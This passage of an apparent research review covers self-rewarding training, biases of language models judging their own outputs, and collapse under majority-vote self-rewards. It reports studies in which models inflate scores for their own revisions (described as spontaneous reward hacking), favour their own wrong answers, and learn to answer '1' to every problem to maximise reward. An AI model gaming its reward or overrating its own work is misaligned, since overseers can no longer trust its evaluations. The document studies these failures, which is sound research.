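| Start | 80.24 | 80.24 | 49.35 | 49.35 |
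| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 | 48.00 | 48.83 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 40.08 | 50.51 |
| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 | not reported | not reported |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 | not reported | not reported |

Llama-3 was still slightly better than at the start after two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, but almost 12 points worse after five. An experiment that stopped after two rounds, as the original one did, would have missed the decline. The comparison with the original is only suggestive, because that model was much larger and used a judging prompt. But size alone did not reliably prevent a decline. A 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell from 55.4 to 49.3 in two rounds of self-rewarding, but rose to 57.5 with CREAM.

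CREAM prevented the collapse on Llama-3, though its gains stopped after the third round. A simpler fix, ordinary DPO with a quarter of the usual weight, reached 81.3 after two rounds, compared with CREAM's 83.4. A hand-chosen constant $C$ also reached 81.3. Using the measured consistency rate therefore seems to improve results more than weaker training alone.

The researchers' explanation for this doesn't quite match their algorithm. CREAM is supposed to learn less from pairs of similar quality, but it applies the same $C$ to every pair in a round. This makes the policy less confident about all the pairs, so the method can't be succeeding by picking out the doubtful ones. A version with a separate rate for each prompt did worse, reaching 82.2 after two rounds. Wang, He and colleagues attribute the worse result to noisy estimates, which is plausible with only five answers per prompt.

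### Consistent but wrong

Wang, He and colleagues call the problem they address accumulated bias, but their measurements look more like noise. Under ordinary self-rewarding, successive versions of Llama-3 agreed on how to rank 39% of pairs at the first comparison and 46% at the next, which is less agreement than random rankings would produce. A judge with a steady bias would agree with its predecessor much more often.

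CREAM's reported agreement was 73% and then 92%. An appendix gives 39% for CREAM's first round as well. If the loss used that figure, it weighted the reversed label more than the original and trained the policy slightly towards the answer it had ranked last. The CREAM paper describes the rate as acceptable, and the model did improve in that round. The rankings at that stage may have carried little information, whether original or reversed.

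The current policy and its predecessor can agree on a wrong ranking. If both always rank longer answers higher, $C$ is 1 and CREAM trains on the bias at full strength. The predecessor is also a poor independent check, since its rankings supplied the labels that trained the current policy.

CREAM's ranking accuracy was at most 70% in the researchers' tests, although agreement between successive models reached 92%. If both figures held for the same pairs, the two models would have given the same wrong order on at least 22% of them, and comparing their rankings wouldn't reveal those errors.

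An outside reward model can supply some of the missing information. When Wang, He and colleagues used one in place of the previous policy to calculate $C$, Llama-2's average after one round was 50.2 instead of 48.8. Llama-3's was almost unchanged, at 81.6 instead of 81.7. In a separate comparison, they used the outside model, with help from the tests' training labels, to choose the winning and losing answers. Llama-3 reached 82.1 after two rounds, slightly less than with CREAM. Llama-2, the weaker model, reached 59.4, almost nine points more than with CREAM, which had made it less confident in its own rankings.

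## Biases in a model's judgment of its own work

Mistakes that successive versions of a judge share may predate the first round of training. Researchers look for them by giving a finished model pairs of answers and varying the answers' author, order, length or format. The bias most relevant to self-evaluation is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above others of equal quality.

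### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was the first controlled study of whether models favour their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written.

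The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the summaries. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. The study had no human ratings of quality, but there is indirect evidence that some of this preference was unjustified. If two models agreed about which of their summaries was better, their average preferences for their own would add up to 1. The total was higher, so on some articles both models preferred their own summary.

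The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 articles. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, even when the models were trained on one collection and tested on the other.

A linear relationship shows that the two scores move together. An experiment could show that recognition causes preference only if it changed recognition and nothing else that affects preference. Panickssery and colleagues tested several alternative explanations.

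- Fine-tuning might have improved the summaries, which would justify a stronger preference. But judges chose the new summaries over the old ones slightly less than half the time.
- Fine-tuning of any kind might have raised self-preference. The researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and these fell on the same line.
- A label naming the author should matter if authorship does. When the researchers swapped the labels on XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that was wrongly labelled as theirs. Llama 2 showed no clear change, and neither did any model on CNN/DailyMail.

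The label test is the most direct, but it shows how a model reacts when told who wrote a text, not whether it can recognize the text unaided. The fine-tuning result could also arise because both prompts ask for a choice between the same two summaries, so a model trained to pick its own may keep doing so when the question changes. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and say that it doesn't prove causation.

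Later studies differ on how well models recognize their own text without such training. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models were asked whether they had written a passage that had ten possible authors. Most scored below 90%, which a model could reach by always answering no. Their guesses at which of the ten had written it were close to chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one they considered best.

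St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested between 13 and 21 models and found that this same habit was a dominant confound. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task and on how the prompt presented the text. But fine-tuning for recognition in one format could carry over to others, and could increase a model's preference for its own answers on AlpacaEval, which extends the 2024 fine-tuning result beyond news summaries.

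A judge might also favour its own text without being able to identify it. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), each of five models was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. A judge that favours predictable text would therefore tend to favour its own. The difference in uncertainty was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

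### Better answers or a biased judge

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Summaries have no answer key, so they can't be used to test this. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks where answers can be checked, namely competition mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judge models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

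To separate justified from harmful self-preference, they looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the judge's own answer is the correct one, choosing it is justified. The harmful rate is

$$P(\text{judge chooses its own answer} \mid \text{its own is wrong and the other is right}).$$

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. On MATH500, when only one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

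These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge has the right answer in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and chooses it in 950 of them. In the other 40 pairs, it chooses its own wrong answer 34 times, a harmful rate of 85%. Yet 950 of the 984 choices it makes in its own favour, or 96.5%, are correct.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the harmful rate fell when judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and fell further in models trained to reason at length. They interpret a high harmful rate as a sign of overconfidence in strong models.

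A high rate may have little to do with authorship, however. A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right, and might choose a wrong answer just as readily if someone else had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took questions on which judge $J$ gave a worse answer than a reference model $R$. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model, $K$, that had also lost to $R$. If $s(a,b)$ is the probability that the judge votes for $a$ over $b$, the self-preference on that question is

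$$\Delta = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R),$$

where $o$ is the answer of each model. Both terms involve the same judge, the same question and the same better answer. Only the author of the worse answer changes.

The researchers applied this baseline to reruns of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. The table shows some of the results, including part of the summarization experiment's rerun. The third column can be calculated from the other two.

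| Judge | Test | Votes for another model's worse answer | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH500 | 35.7% | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 34.1% | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 42.7% | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 42.1% | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 20.6% | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 67.0% | 49.2% | −17.8 |

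On average, the judges' general difficulty with these questions accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The difference was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments. Negative results offset positive ones, so the average hides large differences between judges. Larger models, especially from the Qwen family, often kept a clear preference for themselves, though the MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 questions.

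The negative result for GPT-4 is less conclusive than it looks. GPT-4's substitutes (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B) were all newer models. The method requires only that both summaries lose to the same reference, so the substitutes' summaries may have lost by a smaller margin. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85, but this doesn't rule out a mismatch in any single experiment. The rerun weakens the 2024 evidence that GPT-4 favours itself, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 prefers other models.

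Step-by-step reasoning also looked less reliable at reducing self-preference against the new baseline, since it lowered self-preference in some judges but raised it in several Qwen models. The earlier improvement may have come largely from better judging in general.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, after correction for answer order and generous scoring. Judges favoured other answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken the effect, and revealing who wrote the answers reduced it by only about 8%. Using outside judges' rankings of the same answer as the baseline prevents the answer's quality from distorting the comparison. But a judge that shares a mistaken belief with an answer would rank that answer too high whoever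 wrote it, and this baseline can't separate that error from favouritism.

A judge from another developer may also be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour both their own answers and models that behave like them.

### Steering the judge

Some researchers have tried to remove self-preference by changing the judge's activations, the numbers each of its layers produces as it reads text. In activation steering, researchers find a direction in these numbers associated with some behaviour, then add or subtract it while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a direction in Llama 3 8B that made it claim or deny having written a text.

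Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, applied the idea to self-preference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which compared its own XSUM summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three models from other families voted on which summary was better. The researchers built one steering vector from the difference between the average activations for unbiased and biased verdicts. They optimized another to make the biased choice less likely and the other choice more likely.

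The table shows how often each intervention reversed the judge's original verdict. A good intervention would reverse the biased verdicts and leave the others unchanged. The vectors come from prompts that hid the authors' identities.

| Intervention | Biased choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning about the bias | 0% | 100% | 88% |
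| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Both vectors removed nearly all the biased choices but also reversed many correct ones. The averaged vector reversed most choices in the judge's own favour, whether or not they were justified, as if it simply made the judge pick the other summary. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions, or that a single vector may not be able to capture it at all.

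To see how the side effects could affect accuracy, suppose that 20 of a judge's 100 verdicts are biased and the other 80 are correct, with half of the correct ones favoring the judge's own summary and half favoring the other model's. The averaged vector corrects 19 of the biased verdicts but makes 44 of the correct ones wrong, so the number of correct verdicts falls from 80 to 55. DPO corrects 10 and makes 8 wrong, which raises the number to 82.

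The experiment used one judge and one dataset. Its definition of a biased choice didn't include the baseline that Roytburg and colleagues later proposed, so many of the verdicts that the vectors reversed may have been ordinary mistakes.

### Order, length and formatting

Answer order still affects recent judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench and measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from 50%. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would score zero. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

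Even strong judges can be unreliable on longer texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged each pair of texts in both orders and chose the same position both times for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

Swapping the order of the answers and treating contradictory verdicts as ties removes much of this bias, but it can also discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The paper also found a strong bias towards markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time.

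Length bias is common but not universal. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of four judges, all except Skywork. Answers more than doubled in length over two rounds of self-rewarding training, so the choice of judge could make a large difference there.

### Scores that rise without training

A biased judge can distort results even if no one updates a model's weights. In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, often several times. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) tested six models over repeated rounds of this process. One task was to translate 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English.

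The models marked each translation from 0, for a perfect one, down to −25, losing one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The researchers estimated the true score by comparing the translation with a reference. They defined bias as the average amount by which a model's score exceeded the true one,

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\big),$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's score for translation $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the true score. A model kept a revision only if its own score improved.

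In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. GPT-4 and a human rater both scored this translation −11. GPT-4 then revised it twice but still described the rats as diabetic. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4 raised its own score to 0.

For each of three models, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth, and found no measurable improvement. Measured against these ratings, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did become more fluent, according to an automatic measure.

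Xu and colleagues also imitated the selection step of self-rewarding by having models pick the best of several translations. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.8 points with one translation, 14.1 when it picked the best of four and 20.9 when it picked the best of 32.

Selection would produce some of this increase even if a judge had no preference for its own work. Suppose all the translations are equally good and the judge's scoring errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The judge then picks the translation it overrates most, by an average of 3.1 points when choosing from four and 6.2 when choosing from 32. Keeping only revisions with improved scores has a similar effect, because it favors revisions whose scores were raised by error.

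Testing models on another system's translations comes closer to measuring favouritism. GPT-4 and Gemini scored these translations too harshly at first. After each model rewrote them in its own style, their quality fell but the model's scores did not. When a feedback program with access to the reference translations pointed out errors instead, all three models it helped produced steadily better translations. In the example with the mice, the human score for GPT-4's translation improved from −11 to −1.

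*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) relied more heavily on human judgment. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 both wrote and judged the revisions, revising each of 23 college application essays five times under a written scoring guide. Three trained annotators scored every version without seeing the rest of the exchange.

GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human scores and stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. Human ratings kept rising for grammar and punctuation but levelled off or fell for depth, detail and style. GPT-4 also overrated its own essays, though their human ratings rose in the later rounds.

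Pan and colleagues also had a separate copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay on its own. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the earlier exchange. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores drifted away from the human ratings. When one saw more rounds than the other, the difference from the human ratings was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the two roles exploit the same shortcuts because they share a model. Sharing a model can't be the whole explanation, since the separate copy was also GPT-3.5.

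Both experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and score inflation was generally weaker in the more capable ones, so the results don't show how large the effect is in current models. As models improve, score inflation may also change differently from self-preference, which Roytburg and colleagues found more often in larger judges.

### Biases that follow a common rule

Some of these biases push verdicts the same way on many unrelated prompts. Answer order is the clearest case. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons in which order affected the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose whichever answer came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second answer, by 273 to 27, as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 68 to 38.

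A policy can learn to make almost any response longer or add more markdown to it, so a judge's errors in favour of either can add up across prompts. The policy can't exploit a judge's bias toward answers in a particular position, because position isn't part of the answer. If a developer randomizes the order, that bias adds noise to the labels without rewarding any particular way of writing.

Self-preference is harder to classify. Most of what earlier studies measured seems to come from questions the judge couldn't answer, and these mistakes vary by question. Some large models show self-preference beyond this, which could follow a common rule if the judge is responding to a familiar style, since that style appears in its answers on every subject. When all the candidates come from the same policy, as in self-rewarding training, the judge can't choose between them by author, but it can still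 favor the policy's most typical phrasing.

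## Agreement between a model's own answers as the reward

When a mathematics problem has a single final answer, a model can score its own work without a judging prompt. It solves the problem many times, and training rewards the answer that comes up most often, so the method needs no answer key.

Researchers usually have the correct answers and can use them to check the training loop without letting them affect it. In the chat experiments, most of the evidence of improvement or drift came from other language models, which have their own biases. In mathematics, researchers can compare self-assigned rewards with the correct ones at every step, so reasoning tasks give the clearest measurements of drift.

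### Voting on the answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their method self-rewarded training. Each step of reinforcement learning works as follows.

1. The current policy writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. A program reads the final answer from each solution and ignores solutions without a readable one.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nothing outside the model has confirmed it.
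4. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The algorithm updates the policy once and moves on to new problems.

The update compares each reward with the average for the same problem. If 20 of the 32 solutions end in the answer 7, the average reward is 0.625. Those 20 solutions have above-average rewards, so the update makes them more probable and the other 12 less probable. If all 32 agree, every reward equals the average and the problem has no effect on training.

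Voting can improve a model because its wrong answers often differ from one another. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among six wrong answers. A vote over 32 solutions is then nearly always right, so training on the vote raises the accuracy of single solutions. If a wrong answer has the 40% share instead, the vote is nearly always wrong, and drawing more samples makes the wrong result more certain.

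Zuo and colleagues developed the same reward at about the same time in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), which trains the model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers.

### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward the probability that the model gives to its own text. One uses the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution,

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

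where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The reward is zero if the model was certain of every token and falls as the tokens become less likely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with this and three other confidence rewards, and found that they failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
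|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Average log-probability | Tokens the model considers likely | Repetitive text |
| Negative token entropy | Probability concentrated on a few possible tokens | Repetitive text |
| Probability of the whole solution | A high product of all the token probabilities | Very short answers |

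The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 50 tokens is about 190 times as probable as one of 100 tokens, so rewarding the whole solution's probability favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can raise its average by padding a solution with predictable, repeated phrases.

### Early gains

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past years of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection of competition problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another competition.

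The model's average accuracy peaked at about double that of the starting model, whichever training set it used. On MATH and AIME, training on votes matched training on the correct answers. On DAPO, training on votes reached about 75% of the final accuracy of training on correct answers.

Some of this improvement may come from learning the expected format rather than from better mathematics. Only a solution with a readable final answer can match the vote, so the reward also teaches the format. Yanzhi Zhang and others, cited by He and colleagues, attribute early gains from such rewards to learning the correct format. Training on correct answers teaches the format too, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the improvement is better mathematics.

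### The same answer to every problem

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. At the same point, the self-assigned reward and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. Training on the correct answers instead kept producing gradual improvement.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. When all 32 solutions to a problem end in 1, they agree, so each earns the full reward. With an answer key, the same behaviour would earn a reward only on problems whose answer is 1.

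The collapse was clearest on DAPO, but accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued beyond two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies.

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to choose when to stop.
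- **Freezing the votes.** They took the pseudo-labels from the starting model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model agreed with itself most often, which requires no answer key. Accuracy held up over three passes and was comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

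The easy problems may only have delayed the collapse. The average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which means most solutions already agreed and there was little left to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues say the collapse could still happen with longer training.

A model can also fail when the votes are frozen. He and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates using only those solutions and the original votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. They made the test deliberately extreme by not having the model write new solutions between updates.

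### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues analyse the majority vote by applying the exact RLHF solution to its reward, which is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for every other answer. If the winning answer has probability $p$ before a round, its probability after a full update is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

In a constructed example with $\beta = 1$, a wrong answer has probability 0.55, the right answer has 0.40, and other answers share the remaining 0.05. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins every vote, and each round multiplies its weight by $e$, about 2.72.

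| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

If the right answer had started at 0.55, it would have risen in the same way, because the formula depends only on which answer is most common.

Actual training uses much smaller values of $\beta$. Shafayat and colleagues set it to 0.001, which makes the multiplier $e^{1000}$. A full update would then put practically all the probability on the winner in one round, but the change is gradual because each training step makes only part of that update.

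The theorem of He and colleagues has two assumptions: the same answer wins every vote, and every update makes at least some minimum progress. The winner's probability then approaches 1, and the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. With full updates, this factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when $\beta$ is 1. If $a_0$ is the answer that won the first vote, the policy approaches

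$$\pi_\infty(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y':\,\text{ans}(y')=a_0}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} & \text{if } \text{ans}(y)=a_0,\\[2ex]
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

The policy ends up producing only the solutions that lead to the winning answer, in the same relative proportions as in the starting model. This concentration of probability on responses the model already favoured is called sharpening. He et al. extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which favour the model's existing preferences in other ways.

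They also tested the theorem by training on four problems one at a time, with 1,024 solutions per step. For each problem, the answer that was most common at the start remained so throughout, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

The theorem explains why accuracy rises and then stops improving, but not fully why accuracy falls. Suppose the right answer wins the first vote on 70 of 100 training problems. If the theorem held for each problem separately, accuracy across all 100 would approach 70% and stay there. For a model to end up answering 1 to every problem, the winning answer must change on most of them, which the theorem assumes can't happen.

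Every problem shares the same network, so an update that makes the model more likely to answer 1 on one problem can do the same on others. A habit like this can come to win the vote on every problem and replace the answers that won at first. How much errors on separate problems reinforce one another therefore matters as much as how many errors there are.

### Rise and fall across methods

He and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with DAPO as the training set. At first, majority voting matched or exceeded training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of solutions per problem across all five rewards. Nearly every configuration eventually declined, and even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the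 data.

They conclude that collapse may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. The experiments support this for the rewards tested, though most used one small model. A different design might still use the same internal information more safely.

The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. The model's most likely solution changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

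Training on wrong answers could still help with other problems. In six further runs, the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, yet the model learned to solve two problems that were not in its training data. This evidence is narrow, because the model's answers to the same two problems had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment. Their correct solutions already tended to have high confidence, so a general increase in confidence was likely to help.

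### Small training sets

Whether training collapsed depended on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set but saw most problems only once or twice in the largest. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. The pattern held across three random seeds for the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems.

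Their explanation is that a small set leads the model to memorize particular answers without changing its behaviour elsewhere. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a related reason, which is that once the solutions to each problem in a small set agree, every reward equals the average and training has no further effect, while a large set keeps supplying problems on which the solutions still differ.

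This makes test-time training a relatively safe use of majority voting, since test sets are often small. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on that test and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also found no collapse when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. But they found only limited gains over a majority vote among the starting model's answers, which needs no training and is the fairer comparison.

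Accuracy can rise early in training even when almost all the winning answers used as pseudo-labels are wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which a wrong answer had won a vote among 64 solutions with more than 40% of the votes. At a few early steps, the winning answer was correct on one or two of the problems, and after about 100 steps it was correct on none. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. These gains can't have come from correct pseudo-labels, so an early rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is learning anything true from its votes.

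### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He et al. measure when this failure occurs. Their measure, the model collapse step, is the point in majority-vote training at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%. Models that collapse later should have starting preferences that agree better with correct answers, so they should gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key.

Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training. The time of collapse predicted those gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's accuracy with one attempt and its chance of success with 256 attempts. In a fast version of the test, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on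 correct answers.

Only seven models were tested. Three collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted past step 110, so a strong correlation could come largely from the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the self-assigned reward with the true one, so detecting the collapse this way requires an answer key even though the training does not.

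### Three kinds of reward error

Two sets of rewards can contain the same number of errors and still affect training differently. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of the errors. For $n$ solutions, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the correct reward, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward the policy would assign using its own solutions alone.

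$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i-r_i^*|, \qquad \text{coupling} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i-\tilde r_i|.$$

Noise measures how far the given rewards are from the correct ones, and coupling measures how closely the given rewards follow the policy's own judgment. Skew shows whether the errors tend to reward wrong answers or withhold rewards from right ones. It compares the ratio of missed to undeserved rewards with the ratio random errors would produce.

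A constructed example has two problems with 16 solutions each. On one problem, 12 solutions are right and win the vote. On the other, nine solutions share a wrong answer, three are right, and four have various other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards nine solutions and misses three right ones, so noise is 12/32, or 0.375. Coupling is 1 because the reward is the policy's own vote. In total, 15 solutions are right and 17 are wrong, so random errors would give a ratio of missed right solutions to wrongly rewarded ones of about 0.88, but the actual ratio is 0.33. Skew is therefore −0.55, and the negative sign means that undeserved rewards dominate.

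Tan and colleagues tested each property in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with correct rewards, then added known kinds of errors to the rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused a collapse. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because an undeserved reward makes a mistake more probable, while a missed reward weakens a useful update. Strong coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

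This experiment is more informative than an ordinary training run, where all three properties change together. In the runs with self-assigned rewards, Tan and colleagues found the harmful combination of noise that grew over time, errors that increasingly favoured wrong answers, and rewards that remained closely tied to the policy's own confidence.

### Voting with a second model

The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), trains two policies and pools their answers in one vote. Each policy writes eight solutions to a problem, for the same total as one policy writing 16. The two policies learn from different problems, which keeps them from becoming too similar, and a final step merges their weights into a single model.

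RLER also makes the reward less absolute. If $s$ is an answer's share of the combined vote, its reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)s + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer won the vote}],$$

where $\alpha$ measures the two policies' combined confidence in the winner, and the last term is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the rest. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a winner with 60% of the vote earns 0.84 and a rival with 30% earns 0.12. Training also uses fewer of the winning solutions when confidence is low.

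The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, averaged over six mathematics tests. The last column shows how often at least one of eight solutions was right.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of the vote | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
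| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Votes across reworded questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Tan and colleagues report that RLER improves on the best earlier method by a relative 6.2% (2.2 percentage points) and comes within a relative 3.6% (1.4 percentage points) of training on correct answers.

The last column shows that every self-assigned reward left the model less likely to find a right answer in eight attempts than before training, even where its average accuracy rose. Sharpening made the model better at producing solutions it could already find, but the model lost some that it had found only occasionally. RLER reduced this loss, and only training on correct answers avoided it.

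A second policy can correct the first only when their mistakes differ. When the combined vote was wrong, selecting solutions by RLER's rule lowered the average reward error only from 65.5% to 50.5%. Tan and colleagues say the rule keeps substantially more solutions when the vote is right, but the difference is small (an average of 12.0 versus 11.3).

### Credit for minority answers

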